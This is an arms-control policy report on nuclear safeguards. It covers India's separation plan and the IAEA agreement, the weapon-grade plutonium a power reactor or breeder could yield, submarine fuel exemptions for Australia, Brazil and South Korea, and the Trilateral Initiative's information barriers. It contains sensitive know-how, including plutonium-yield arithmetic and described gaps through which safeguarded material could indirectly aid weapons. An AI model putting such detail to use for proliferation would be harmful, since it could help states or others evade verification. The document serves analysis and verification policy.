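The plan was a statement of Indian policy. The legal obligations are in the *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (INFCIRC/754), which took effect on 11 May 2009. Negotiators used the rules for item-specific agreements, according to the IAEA cover note to the draft.

The list of facilities in India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA was blank when the two sides signed it. India adds a facility by notifying the IAEA in writing, "on the basis of its sole determination", and safeguards apply from the day the agency receives the notice. The agreement also covers foreign material and equipment that India has promised a supplier to keep under safeguards, and any nuclear material produced with them.

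Once India lists a facility, the usual item-specific ban on any military use applies. The IAEA can inspect every listed facility, whereas under a voluntary offer it usually selects a few. How often it can visit a reactor depends on the largest of three quantities: the nuclear material inside, the yearly throughput and the amount of plutonium the reactor could make in a year. Above 60 kg of plutonium, inspectors have a right of access at all times. Mian and colleagues estimate that a typical Indian reactor makes about 120 kg a year in normal operation, about twice that threshold.

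Safeguards on a listed facility end only when India and the IAEA jointly determine that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. The United States could withdraw 100 kg of plutonium from safeguards by giving notice. To do the same, India would need the IAEA's agreement and would have to place an equivalent quantity of plutonium under safeguards in exchange, with a similar or higher share of fissionable isotopes.

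The plan is weakest on what happens if foreign fuel stops arriving. In it, India accepted safeguards "in perpetuity", but only after listing American assurances about fuel. The introduction to the safeguards agreement repeats this link and adds that India may take "corrective measures", which the agreement does not define, to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign supplies fail. A second analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2008) concluded that India could not remove imported items from safeguards on its own, but had made the duration of safeguards on its home-built reactors depend on a reliable fuel supply.

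If India tested another weapon and its suppliers cut off uranium, India could argue that "corrective measures" include taking a home-built reactor off the list of safeguarded facilities and fuelling it from domestic mines. The IAEA could answer that the binding articles don't allow India to do this alone and require a joint decision. The articles support the IAEA's reading, but India insisted on the phrase "corrective measures" and would have had little reason to if it meant nothing.

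### Civilian, military and in between

Robertson and Carlson argue in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* that the plan produced three categories, "civilian safeguarded", "civilian unsafeguarded" and "military", although it appears to create only two. The unsafeguarded civilian category was visible from the start, because India called three heavy-water plants and nine research institutes civilian but saw no reason for inspections there. Most of the institutes are harmless, and one is a cancer centre. The heavy-water plants matter more, because heavy water can go to civilian or military reactors and the plan does not restrict where India sends it.

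Breeder reactors and reprocessing plants are a greater concern because they can support electricity production and also supply plutonium that no inspector has counted. Robertson and Carlson add that some civilian facilities may contribute to India's unsafeguarded stock even while operating under the safeguards agreement.

This could happen, for example, at facilities that come under safeguards only temporarily. A plant that India has not listed is open to inspection while it holds safeguarded material. India offered the Tarapur reprocessing plant on this basis, in "campaign" mode. A campaign is the period between cleanings of the plant's chemical equipment. When spent fuel from a safeguarded reactor arrives, inspectors follow it through the process, and the plutonium it yields remains under safeguards. After a cleaning, India can process spent fuel from a military reactor with no inspectors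 present. If the two kinds of fuel have to be processed together, safeguards cover the whole run, and India and the IAEA then agree which part of the output stays under safeguards.

Another provision lets India use safeguarded uranium alongside other fuel in an unlisted reactor if it tells the IAEA and the agency arranges to monitor it. If the safeguarded fuel contains less than 30 percent of the fissionable isotopes in the reactor, only a matching share of the new plutonium comes under safeguards. For example, if the share is 20 percent and the reactor makes 100 kg of plutonium, safeguards apply to 20 kg and the other 80 kg is exempt. At a share of 30 percent, all 100 kg would be covered.

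In that example, the imported fuel helps sustain the chain reaction that makes the exempt plutonium. India has promised not to use safeguarded items for any military purpose, so putting the 80 kg into weapons would arguably break the agreement, but inspectors would have no right to track the plutonium. In *India's Nuclear Safeguards*, Carlson (2018) calls the result an "unverified grey zone" and concludes that the arrangements cannot verify that safeguarded material brings no military benefit.

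This criticism is about what the rules allow and does not depend on India having mixed fuel in this way. Robertson and Carlson propose that India give up the options that let it use safeguarded items to make unsafeguarded material. They also want the sensitive parts of its power industry under continuous safeguards. India could give up those options without revealing anything about its weapons programme, but continuous safeguards would affect the breeders and reprocessing plants, which it has refused to open.

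### How much plutonium one power reactor could make

The eight power reactors on the military side matter because they are much larger than the research reactors that make India's weapon-grade plutonium. Most of the eight generate 220 megawatts of electricity and about 750 megawatts of heat.

Plutonium forms when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. If the fuel stays in the reactor for a long time, some of the plutonium absorbs more neutrons and turns into heavier isotopes that are less suitable for weapons. Operators who want weapon-grade plutonium therefore remove the fuel early. Heavy-water reactors can change fuel while running, which makes early removal easier than in most power reactors.

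Burn-up, the heat produced per tonne of uranium, measures how long fuel has been in use. In an Indian reactor, fuel used to generate electricity typically reaches about 6,700 megawatt-days per tonne, while fuel used to make weapon-grade plutonium reaches about 1,000.

Suppose the reactor runs at full power for 292 days, or 80 percent of the year, and makes 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. The heat it produces is

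750 megawatts × 292 days = 219,000 megawatt-days,

and the plutonium is

219,000 × 0.9 grams ≈ 197 kg.

The uranium the reactor needs is its heat output divided by the burn-up, which is 219 tonnes in weapons mode (219,000 ÷ 1,000) and about 33 tonnes in electricity mode (219,000 ÷ 6,700).

Two published estimates are close to these results, although their authors disagreed about the deal.

| | Example | Mian and colleagues | Tellis |
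|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the year at full power | 80% | 60–80% | 79% |
| Weapon-grade plutonium per year | 197 kg | 150–200 kg | 193 kg |
| Uranium per year, weapons mode | 219 tonnes | 222 tonnes | 219 tonnes |
| Uranium per year, electricity mode | 33 tonnes | 32 tonnes | 33 tonnes |

A yearly output of 197 kg of plutonium is enough for 39 simple bombs at 5 kg each. Mian and colleagues calculated that one reactor used in this way would raise India's output of weapon-grade plutonium six to eight times. The reactor would also need about 186 extra tonnes of uranium a year, over 60 percent of what Indian mines were producing in 2006.

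The 197 kg is an upper limit. The reactor's refuelling machines would have to replace fuel almost seven times as fast as usual to keep it at full power. Mian and colleagues thought this went beyond the machines' normal design but might be possible. If the machines worked at their normal pace, the reactor would have to run at about 15 percent of full power, and its plutonium output would fall in proportion.

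### The fungibility argument

Before the deal, most of India's power reactors competed with the weapons programme for domestic uranium. The fungibility argument is that imports ended much of this competition. Foreign uranium would go only to safeguarded reactors, and inspectors would confirm that it stayed there, but each imported tonne would free a tonne of domestic uranium that India could use for weapons.

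According to Mian and colleagues, the heavy-water reactors on the civilian side needed about 300 tonnes of uranium a year, as much as all of India's mines produced at the time. Buying it abroad would free the same amount of domestic uranium. The military side also needed uranium, including fuel for its eight power reactors. They estimated that India would have a surplus of 75 to 125 tonnes a year after 2014 if it also opened a planned mine in the Nalgonda district.

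That surplus would not be enough to run a whole reactor in weapons mode, but India could run part of one that way. Mian and colleagues estimated that this could produce an extra 60 to 100 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for 12 to 20 bombs. India could also recover uranium from the lightly used fuel and burn it in other reactors, which would reduce the extra uranium needed for a full reactor from about 190 tonnes a year to 130.

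In December 2005 K. Subrahmanyam, a former head of India's National Security Advisory Board, wrote that India should classify as many power reactors as possible as civilian, so that it could run them on imported uranium and save its own for making weapon-grade plutonium. He was not speaking for the government, but his article shows that the approach feared by the deal's opponents also had a prominent Indian advocate.

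Safeguards cannot detect this substitution, because nobody diverts anything and the accounts still balance. The same argument could apply to AI chips that a state imports for civilian data centres.

### Tellis's reply

Tellis, who defended the deal, argued that India already had enough uranium for any arsenal it was likely to want. India had reasonably assured reserves of 54,636 tonnes, of which about 41,000 would remain after losses in mining and processing. Running all its heavy-water power reactors for electricity, together with its weapons reactors, would take fewer than 15,000 tonnes over their remaining lives, including only about 1,000 tonnes for the weapons reactors.

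Demand exceeded the reserves in only one of his scenarios, in which India used all eight military-side power reactors solely to make weapon-grade plutonium until they closed. Those reactors and the research reactors would then need 56,000 to 91,000 tonnes of uranium. If India used only a quarter of each power reactor's core this way, which he considered more realistic, the same reactors would need 21,000 to 30,000 tonnes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006) summary of his work.

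He also thought India was unlikely to use power reactors for weapons on a large scale. Their fuel costs more to make and is harder to reprocess than research-reactor fuel. Making weapons plutonium would require faster refuelling, but the refuelling machines already broke down at their normal pace, and India would need a new factory to make enough fuel. Running the reactors at low power instead would cut electricity production by about 85 percent in a country with severe power shortages. India's nuclear establishment wanted another research reactor for weapons plutonium, which would avoid these problems.

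Much of the disagreement arises because Tellis counted uranium in the ground, whereas Mian and colleagues counted what India could mine and process each year, which limits the fuel available to its reactors. Tellis accepted that there was a shortage in 2006, but he blamed it on the government's decision in the early 1990s not to expand mines and mills, and he expected it to end within several years. Mian and colleagues were less sure it would, because people living near existing mines opposed new ones and two state governments had not approved them.

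Imports therefore mattered most while mining was slow, when they spared India a choice between electricity and plutonium, even if it had enough ore to do both eventually. Their effect would shrink as new mines opened.

Tellis had stronger evidence about India's intentions. India's reprocessing plants could handle at least 250 tonnes of spent fuel a year, but the country was separating only 24 to 40 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, which would take less than 50 tonnes of lightly used fuel. He inferred that India was limiting its arsenal by choice. This is a reasonable reading of its behaviour up to 2006, but a later government might act differently if China or Pakistan built more weapons.

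Critics also objected on legal grounds. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty rules out helping non-nuclear-weapon states "in any way" to make nuclear weapons, and India is such a state under the treaty's terms. Critics said that freeing uranium for bombs was a form of help. Tellis replied that Article III allows exports under safeguards and does not require the buyer to put its whole programme under them. Congress added that requirement to American law in 1978, and the suppliers adopted it later. Canada, China, France, Russia and the United States had all supplied fuel to safeguarded Indian facilities before.

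He also argued that if freeing resources broke the treaty, selling India oil would break it too, because oil could replace nuclear electricity. This comparison is less convincing, because uranium is a direct input to a bomb and India was short of it, so importing uranium relieved the shortage much more directly than importing oil would. But the legal point does not depend on the comparison, since the treaty permits safeguarded trade and has no rule about what a buyer does with the domestic material it saves.

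### Plutonium stocks and reactors since the deal

Mian and colleagues estimated that India had about 500 kg of weapon-grade plutonium in 2006. Ahmed reports an estimate by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, that India had 590 kg, plus or minus 200 kg, at the end of 2014. At 5 kg per bomb, 590 kg would be enough for about 118 bombs.

These figures do not show a large increase after the deal, but they are poor evidence against one. Outside experts have no measurements from inside the programme, so they calculate the stock from assumptions about how India's two weapons reactors have operated. Ahmed assumes that the reactors ran more of the time and that a bomb needs only 4 kg of plutonium, and estimates 148 to 198 bombs. If India had run a power reactor for a few months to make weapons-grade plutonium, an estimate based on the two weapons reactors would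 not include that plutonium.

Plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel adds far more uncertainty. India had separated about 5.1 tonnes of it outside safeguards, officially for its breeder reactors. At 8 kg per bomb, that would be enough for more than 600 bombs. This reactor-grade plutonium is harder to use in weapons, but one of India's 1998 tests reportedly used it. The United States also tested a device in 1962 with plutonium below weapon grade.

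In 2016 the IPFM began counting this stock as military. Ahmed argues that Pakistan also has to plan for the possibility that India will use it in weapons. India may not intend to, but its neighbours have little reason to accept the civilian explanation because India keeps the material outside safeguards and calls it strategic.

India appears to have carried out the part of the plan that concerned existing power reactors. In 2017 Ahmed listed eight thermal power reactors outside safeguards, the same eight that India had withheld in 2006. Imports have since added to the civilian side. Wadhwa (2026) reports that the Russian company TVEL agreed in 2024 to supply lifetime fuel for two more reactors at Kudankulam. Because such imports must be under safeguards, coverage can grow without India reclassifying anything on the military side.

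The benefits for Indian electricity have been smaller than both governments hoped. Tellis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India*, still calls nuclear power in India an "unfulfilled promise". India has also sought full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members were reportedly discussing a requirement for clear and strict separation of civilian and non-civilian facilities. Carlson judged in 2018 that India's arrangements did not meet that standard.

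### The breeder at Kalpakkam

The Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor first went critical, or sustained a nuclear chain reaction, on 6 April 2026. India had begun building it in 2004 and planned to start it in 2010, according to the IPFM's *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026). By 2026 its estimated cost had more than doubled, to 81.8 billion rupees.

A breeder makes more plutonium than it consumes. The core of this one burns reactor-grade plutonium, and a surrounding blanket of depleted uranium captures escaping neutrons. The plutonium that forms in the blanket is weapon-grade. Mian and colleagues estimated that the reactor could make about 135 kg of it a year, with a plausible range of 109 to 164 kg. The South Asian Voices (2026) figure is 140 kg, enough for 35 warheads at 4 kg each.

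If India put the blanket plutonium into weapons, it would have to replace some of what the core had burned. On Mian and colleagues' assumptions, the core would need roughly 120 kg of plutonium a year from elsewhere. India could take this from its unsafeguarded reactor-grade stock, in effect exchanging plutonium that is awkward to use in a bomb for a similar amount that is well suited to one.

India's separation plan kept the breeders outside safeguards, describing them as a research programme whose technology needed time to mature. Anil Kakodkar, then head of India's Department of Atomic Energy, said the programme could not go on the civilian list because India needed it for both long-term energy security and "the minimum credible deterrent". His statement does not prove that India will make weapons material in the breeders, but it makes it hard to see the exclusion as only a way to protect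 new technology.

Mian and colleagues note that without the 2006 deal, the breeder would have stayed outside safeguards and produced the same amount of plutonium. Critics can reasonably say that the United States gave up its best chance to put the breeder under safeguards when it accepted its exclusion.

The reactor will not add to India's stock of usable plutonium until workers remove the blanket and chemically separate the plutonium in it. The plant intended for the breeder's spent fuel is now due in December 2029, 15 years late. According to South Asian Voices, Pakistani planners worry that India will eventually run five unsafeguarded breeders, which could make 700 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year. Under the separation plan, any later breeders will come under safeguards only if India classifies them as civilian.

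## Nuclear material removed from safeguards for submarine reactors

States without nuclear weapons can also take nuclear material out of safeguards for military uses other than explosives, which in practice means fuel for naval reactors. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's 1972 template for comprehensive safeguards agreements sets the conditions. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are negotiating with the agency over submarines, and the Australian plan involves weapon-grade uranium.

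### What paragraph 14 requires

In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, calls the paragraph a loophole (Rauf 2026). The governments that negotiated the template included it deliberately. According to VCDNP (2023), a Vienna research centre on disarmament, they worked from a note by the agency's director general that already allowed for uses such as submarine reactors, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not prohibit them.

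Under the IAEA template, a state that wants to use the exemption has to meet these conditions:

- It tells the agency what the activity is and confirms that it has not promised, under other safeguards, to use the material only for peaceful purposes.
- It undertakes not to use the material in nuclear weapons or other explosives while safeguards are suspended.
- It makes an arrangement with the agency that identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
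- It keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and of any exports.
- It accepts safeguards again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The agency has to agree to each arrangement, but only to its timing, procedures and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

An IAEA official explained at a 2024 meeting in Geneva that a state must report all the nuclear material it imports or produces, including material meant for submarines, and that safeguards apply until an arrangement to exempt the material takes effect. The agency should therefore know how much material a state has before any of it leaves safeguards. *Strengthening the NPT Safeguards Regime for Naval Nuclear Propulsion Development* (Delaflora Cassol and Revill, 2025) summarises the meeting, where Australia,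 Brazil and China also set out their positions.

### Australia's sealed reactors

Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight conventionally armed, nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, its security partnership with Britain and the United States. It will receive the fuel inside complete, welded reactor units, and it has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make reactor fuel for the programme. Rauf puts the fuel's enrichment at 93 to 97.3 percent and expects each core to last about 33 years without refuelling.

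China's representative in Geneva, Shen Jian, said the eight submarines would need 1.6 to 2 tonnes of uranium in total, or 200 to 250 kg each, but Rauf gives about 2 tonnes for each submarine. His figure is probably too high, because the American reserve that supplies US submarines and aircraft carriers, as well as British submarines, shrinks by less than 3 tonnes a year, enough for only one core of that size. Even on Shen's estimate, each submarine would carry eight to ten significant quantities, enough for several bombs.

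Australia cannot receive any of this fuel until it has an arrangement with the IAEA. The AUKUS partners wrote that condition into their own treaty, which took effect in January 2025, according to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. The condition gives the agency some leverage over the terms, although paragraph 14 also requires it to agree "as promptly as possible".

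Australia and the IAEA were still discussing where to draw the material balance area for the submarine programme and how to inspect its new facilities in June 2026, when Australia updated the agency's Board of Governors in *Agenda item 11* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). IAEA inspectors had already visited relevant sites at short notice and taken environmental samples. Australia says the final arrangement will let the agency confirm that nobody has diverted declared material or misused declared facilities, and that the country has no undeclared nuclear activities.

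### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil has wanted a nuclear submarine since 1979 and is developing the reactor and fuel itself. Its navy will enrich the uranium and make the fuel elements, and is building a prototype reactor on land. The uranium will be low-enriched, below 20 percent and possibly as low as 5 percent.

Argentina and ABACC, the agency through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear facilities, are also parties to Brazil's safeguards agreement. Article 13 provides for "special procedures" when a state uses nuclear material for propulsion. Brazil describes these as verification measures designed for submarine fuel, and an earlier treaty with Argentina calls propulsion a peaceful use. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's template, by contrast, comes under the heading of "non-peaceful activities" and describes a period without safeguards. Rauf considers the two provisions essentially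 the same in scope, so the difference may depend on what the negotiators agree.

Brazil submitted its proposal in May 2022 and had held four rounds of talks by July 2024. In April 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that Brazil and Australia were still going through the process, according to fnnews (2026). Rauf reports that the agency's member states do not clearly know what procedures are under discussion in either case.

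Grossi warned in 2021 that AUKUS could set a precedent for other countries, as reported in PINA's *IAEA chief* (2021). In September 2026, South Korea formally asked for talks on its own arrangement, and it hopes to launch a submarine in the mid-2030s, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). South Korea has promised to keep its non-proliferation commitments, but Rauf recalls that it once failed to report experiments with uranium enrichment and plutonium separation.

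| | Australia | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 93–97.3% | Below 20% | 20% or lower, as planned |
| Source of fuel | United States or Britain | Brazilian navy | United States, as planned |
| Refuelling | None for about 33 years | About every 7–10 years, or sooner | Probably similar to Brazil |
| Additional Protocol in force | Yes | No | Yes |
| Talks with the IAEA in 2026 | Continuing | Continuing | Formally requested in September |

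Australia's fuel would be more useful to a bomb-maker than Brazil's, which would need much more enrichment first. But Brazil already has enrichment technology, while Australia has no plant that could process its fuel.

### How inspectors could check the fuel

Grossi says the IAEA needs a technical way to confirm that the material on board when a submarine leaves port is still there, unchanged, when it returns. Ordinary accounting is difficult because a reactor consumes its fuel. For a core, the calculation would be

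uranium-235 unaccounted for = amount loaded − amount consumed − amount left in the spent fuel.

A core might start with 250 kg of uranium-235 and have 100 kg left at the end. All the material is accounted for if the reactor consumed 150 kg. But consumption depends on how hard the submarine ran its reactor, which a navy would want to keep secret. If inspectors could estimate consumption only to within 20 percent, they would be unsure about 30 kg, which is more than the significant quantity of 25 kg.

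Seals could avoid this problem. If inspectors know what went into a reactor and can show that nobody has opened it, they do not need to know how much fuel it has used. Rauf suggests that the IAEA measure Australia's fuel before the supplier closes the reactor. The agency would also mark the unit, seal the reactor compartment and check the seals in port at least once a year. Inspectors could also study the design, under controls that protect its secrets, to confirm that reaching the fuel would require cutting through the hull. Rauf presents several of these measures as questions, and the parties have not announced agreement on any of them.

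The first measurement may be the hardest to arrange. It would have to take place at an American or British naval plant, and both countries can keep such plants closed to inspectors under their voluntary-offer agreements. They must still report the transfer of material to Australia (IAEA, 2023). Without its own measurement, the agency would have to rely on that report to know what the reactor contains. A false report would require the supplier's help, so it seems a smaller risk than someone removing fuel later.

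Brazil will have to open its reactors to refuel them, so permanent seals would not work. Rauf proposes putting a serial number on every fuel element and having inspectors attend each refuelling. Between refuellings, inspectors would check seals on the reactor hatch, and spent fuel would go into safeguarded storage. Refuelling would let inspectors count the fuel every few years, but it would also give Brazil a legitimate reason to have the equipment and skills for removing it.

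### The dispute over weapon-grade fuel

China has called AUKUS a "textbook case of nuclear proliferation". Shen argued that enough uranium for more than 60 weapons would leave safeguards, and that the IAEA could not effectively supervise that uranium inside a reactor whose details are secret. Other countries might then ask for the same treatment. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) says AUKUS would be the first transfer of naval reactors and weapon-grade uranium from a nuclear-weapon state to a non-nuclear-weapon state. India has leased nuclear submarines from the Soviet Union and later Russia, but Russian naval fuel is generally less enriched, and India has no comprehensive safeguards agreement to which paragraph 14 could apply.

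China does not object to Brazil's submarine in the same way, because Brazil uses low-enriched uranium, makes its own fuel and involves ABACC. China also opposes AUKUS as a military alliance in its region, so its concern is not only about safeguards. But the safeguards argument does not depend on China's motives, and Rauf, who has followed the issue since 1987, makes much of the same argument.

Australia replies that removing the fuel would be very complex and would leave the submarine inoperable. The uranium would then need chemical processing before anyone could use it in a weapon. Australia has no plant for this processing and says it will not seek one. The IAEA can check that none exists. Britain, speaking for the three AUKUS partners in FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), adds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits transfers at any level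 of enrichment if they are not for weapons and comply with safeguards.

These are good reasons to think Australia could not easily make a bomb in secret. It would have to take a submarine out of service, cut it open and process the fuel at a hidden plant, in a country where inspectors can visit sites at short notice. Rauf asks whether a future government could reverse the promises. It could, but building the necessary plants would take time and might attract attention.

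The precedent is a bigger concern, because most of these protections come from Australia's choices and paragraph 14 does not require them. A country without an Additional Protocol could ask to exempt weapon-grade uranium it had enriched itself, for reactors its own engineers could open. According to Rauf, the AUKUS partners first said they would set the standard for all such programmes, then said it would cover only their own after China and others objected. A later applicant could therefore argue that the Australian terms do not apply to it.

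Paragraph 14 also leaves unclear when the exemption begins. It suspends safeguards "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity", but does not specify whether making or storing submarine fuel counts as one. Suppose a navy removes 1,000 kg of highly enriched uranium from safeguards, loads 900 kg into reactors and stores the other 100 kg. The navy would report the total correctly, but if the store is exempt, inspectors could not check that the 100 kg is still there. Australia would largely avoid this problem by importing sealed reactors. For Brazil, the size of the problem depends largely on whether inspectors can follow the uranium through the navy's enrichment and fuel plants, as Rauf recommends.

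China wants all interested member states to settle such questions together. The AUKUS partners say that each country has the right to negotiate with the agency in confidence, and that the Board will receive the finished arrangement for "appropriate action". The agency took a similar position in 1978, when it told Australia that the Board would have to consider each case. That wording leaves unclear whether the Board could reject an arrangement. The EU (2026) has asked that any proliferation risks be fully considered, while noting Australia's promises on enrichment and reprocessing.

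### An exemption for a named purpose

Paragraph 14 lets a non-nuclear-weapon state exempt material from safeguards for a stated military activity. The state has to report how much material it is using and accept safeguards again when the use ends. By contrast, a nuclear-weapon state can withdraw material to make bombs, and India can keep a whole reactor off its civilian list without saying what it will do with the plutonium. A rule like paragraph 14 could apply to AI chips that a state reserves for a particular military task.

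Paragraph 14 sets only weak limits on quantity and time. The state has to report the total, but there is no maximum. The template's general exemption for small amounts of plutonium and enriched uranium is capped at 1 kg in total, adjusted for enrichment, unless the Board allows more. The submarine exemption could cover hundreds of kilograms in one reactor. It also has no fixed end date, so material in an Australian submarine could stay outside normal safeguards for more than three decades.

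Naming the purpose can still help other governments judge whether the quantity is reasonable, since a reactor needs a limited amount of fuel. They would have reason to question a report of 5 tonnes of uranium for one small submarine. But the IAEA's agreement cannot cover how the state uses the material, and outsiders know little about naval reactors. The Chinese and Rauf estimates for one Australian submarine differ by a factor of eight to ten, so a state could probably greatly overstate its needs before outsiders could show that the figure was wrong.

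## Inspection inside military programmes: the Trilateral Initiative and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Voluntary offers, India's separation plan and the submarine exemption all keep inspectors away from military activities. Two other arrangements were meant to let them in. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA designed a way to check plutonium from nuclear weapons without revealing weapon design secrets, but never put it into use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all chemical weapons for every party and gives inspectors access to military sites.

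### Surplus weapons material

Shea, who ran the IAEA office for the Trilateral Initiative, reports in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the United States placed 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2 tonnes of plutonium under its voluntary offer in 1993. The Initiative began in September 1996 and aimed at a stricter commitment than the voluntary offer. Each state would decide which surplus material to submit and when, but inspections would be compulsory and the state could not withdraw the material later.

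Ordinary safeguards were unsuitable because inspectors measure exactly what a container holds, and a weapon component's mass, shape and isotopic composition can all be secret. Revealing them to an international agency might also breach Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The negotiators considered options ranging from covering only material that no longer had any classified properties to following warheads from the moment they left their missiles. They chose to accept plutonium in classified forms without trying to prove that it had come from a dismantled warhead. That made the task achievable, but it meant inspectors would be able to confirm only that a container held weapon-grade plutonium.

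### What the instruments measure

The system would test each container for three properties, or "attributes". Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, a joint paper by American, Russian and IAEA specialists, list them:

- The container holds plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in American and Russian weapons.
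- The mass of plutonium is above an agreed minimum, which the parties would probably set separately for each stockpile.

A gamma-ray detector covers the first two. Each isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so their pattern shows whether plutonium is present and in what proportions. Measuring the mass also requires a neutron counter. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons at once, and the rate of these bursts indicates how much plutonium-240 there is. Ignoring the small amounts of other isotopes,

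total plutonium = plutonium-240 + (plutonium-240 ÷ isotope ratio).

Suppose the instruments measure 60 grams of plutonium-240 and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.06. The container then holds 1,000 grams of plutonium-239, for a total of 1,060 grams of plutonium. If the agreed minimum is 500 grams, the container passes all three tests. Inspectors see only the three passes, not the ratio or the mass, so a container with 4 kg would give them the same result.

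### How the information barrier works

An information barrier is the equipment that hides the measurements and lets only the yes-or-no answers out. In the design that Langner and colleagues describe, a measurement goes through these steps:

1. Staff put the container into a shielded chamber and close the doors.
2. The system runs in secure mode, its default setting. Nobody can attach a monitor or printer.
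3. The detectors send their readings to simple computers in a shielded cabinet. The computers have no hard drives, their software sits on chips that nobody can rewrite, and they keep secret data only in memory that empties when the power goes off.
4. The computers compare the results with the thresholds, and a one-way link carries the answers to a display outside.
5. If anyone breaks into the system during the measurement, a separate device called a "security watchdog" cuts the power and the readings disappear. The power stays off until the system is back in open mode, which is for unclassified material only.

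The inspected state, or host, must be sure that no secrets get out, but inspectors also need to know that the machine's results are real. A machine rigged to show three passes every time would look the same from outside. Specialists call the inspectors' difficulty the authentication problem.

In open mode, inspectors can measure unclassified plutonium with all the raw data visible and check that the machine gives correct results. The host then switches to secure mode and measures the classified item. The detectors and computers receive no signal indicating which mode is on, so it would be hard to program them to give correct results in open mode and false ones in secure mode. Every start-up also includes a calibration, a background reading and a test with californium, a known source of neutrons.

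This only partly solves the problem, because the host supplies the unclassified samples and they may be very different from weapon components. The American team was therefore developing a simulator to imitate a detector's electrical pulses, so that inspectors could test the electronics with their own signals.

The parties also discussed who should build the machines. If the IAEA built them, the host's security review might take as long as 18 months. The parties preferred to have the host build several identical copies. The IAEA would take some away to examine and seal the rest for use. If the host builds ten and rigs one, the IAEA has an even chance of taking the rigged one when it picks five at random. If the host rigs all ten, every machine the IAEA examines will be rigged. The method still depends on the examiners being able to recognise tampering.

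Inspectors could measure a random sample of containers instead of every one. The working group assumed that the removal of about 1 percent of the stock could signal a strategic change, and used that figure to set the sample size. If 1 percent of the containers are missing or false, the chance that a random sample of n includes none of them is about 0.99ⁿ. A sample of 300 brings that chance below 5 percent, even for a store with 10,000 containers.

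### What the parties demonstrated

American specialists showed the first prototype to Russian and IAEA colleagues at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in June 1999. A second demonstration followed there on 16 August 2000, outside the Trilateral Initiative but with many of the same experts. The second machine tested six attributes instead of three. The new ones were the plutonium's age, its symmetry and the absence of oxide, which helps show that the plutonium is metal.

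The team first measured two unclassified samples in open mode, then switched to secure mode and measured a component from a nuclear weapon in front of a Russian delegation. The Russians chose one of the earlier samples for a second measurement in secure mode, to check that the answers stayed the same. Finally, the team showed that the watchdog shut the machine down when someone tried to get past the barrier. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the team did all this without releasing classified information.

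Both prototypes had intermittent faults in secure mode that did not appear in open mode. The engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes because the barrier also blocked diagnostic data. Langner and colleagues suggested a separate display of error codes that only the host could read. This display would need its own one-way link, because inspectors would otherwise have to trust the host not to use the channel to interfere.

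### Why no agreement took effect

By November 2001 Russia and the United States were close to a model verification agreement, according to Shea. They had essentially settled the first arrangements for a Russian store at Mayak and an American one at Savannah River. But the new administrations of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin were less interested than their predecessors, and a separate plutonium deal in 2000 had already drawn attention away. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement but did not get it. In September 2002 the parties declared the work a success and ended it.

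The United States and Russia also disagreed about what to submit for inspection. The United States wanted to submit whole plutonium cores, known as pits, and expected Russia to submit roughly the same amount in the same form. Russia wanted to melt its pits into 2 kg balls first, which would have hidden their original shape from everyone, however well the information barrier worked.

In its final report, the working group found no technical obstacle to an inspection mission. The demonstrations alone could not support so strong a conclusion, because nobody had run the system for years on a large stockpile and the authentication problem was only partly solved. Still, the timing suggests that politics ended the project. *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament* (Rockwood and Shea, 2015) describes the framework as ready for any nuclear-armed state to finish and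 use.

The United States placed the plutonium store at Savannah River under its voluntary offer as a temporary measure. It said it would change the terms once a trilateral agreement took effect. None did, so the United States kept its right to withdraw the plutonium.

### One set of rules for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the five nuclear-weapon states. Under Article I, every party promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, acquire, keep or use chemical weapons, and agrees to destroy any it has. India decides for itself which of its reactors are military, but under the Convention it accepted the same duties as every other party and wrote them into its law, as NACWC's *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law* records.

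A new party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them. It also declares civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks these declarations and watches as weapons are destroyed. Armies owned most of the weapons, so OPCW inspectors had to work at military depots and former weapons plants from the start.

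Almost a third of the declarations were still outstanding at the end of 1999, more than two years after the Convention took effect, according to Trapp's *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019). The United States was late in passing the necessary law and declaring its chemical industry. Parties also disagreed about which former weapons-development sites they had to declare. The OPCW generally treated these failures as administrative problems and offered help, which improved compliance over time.

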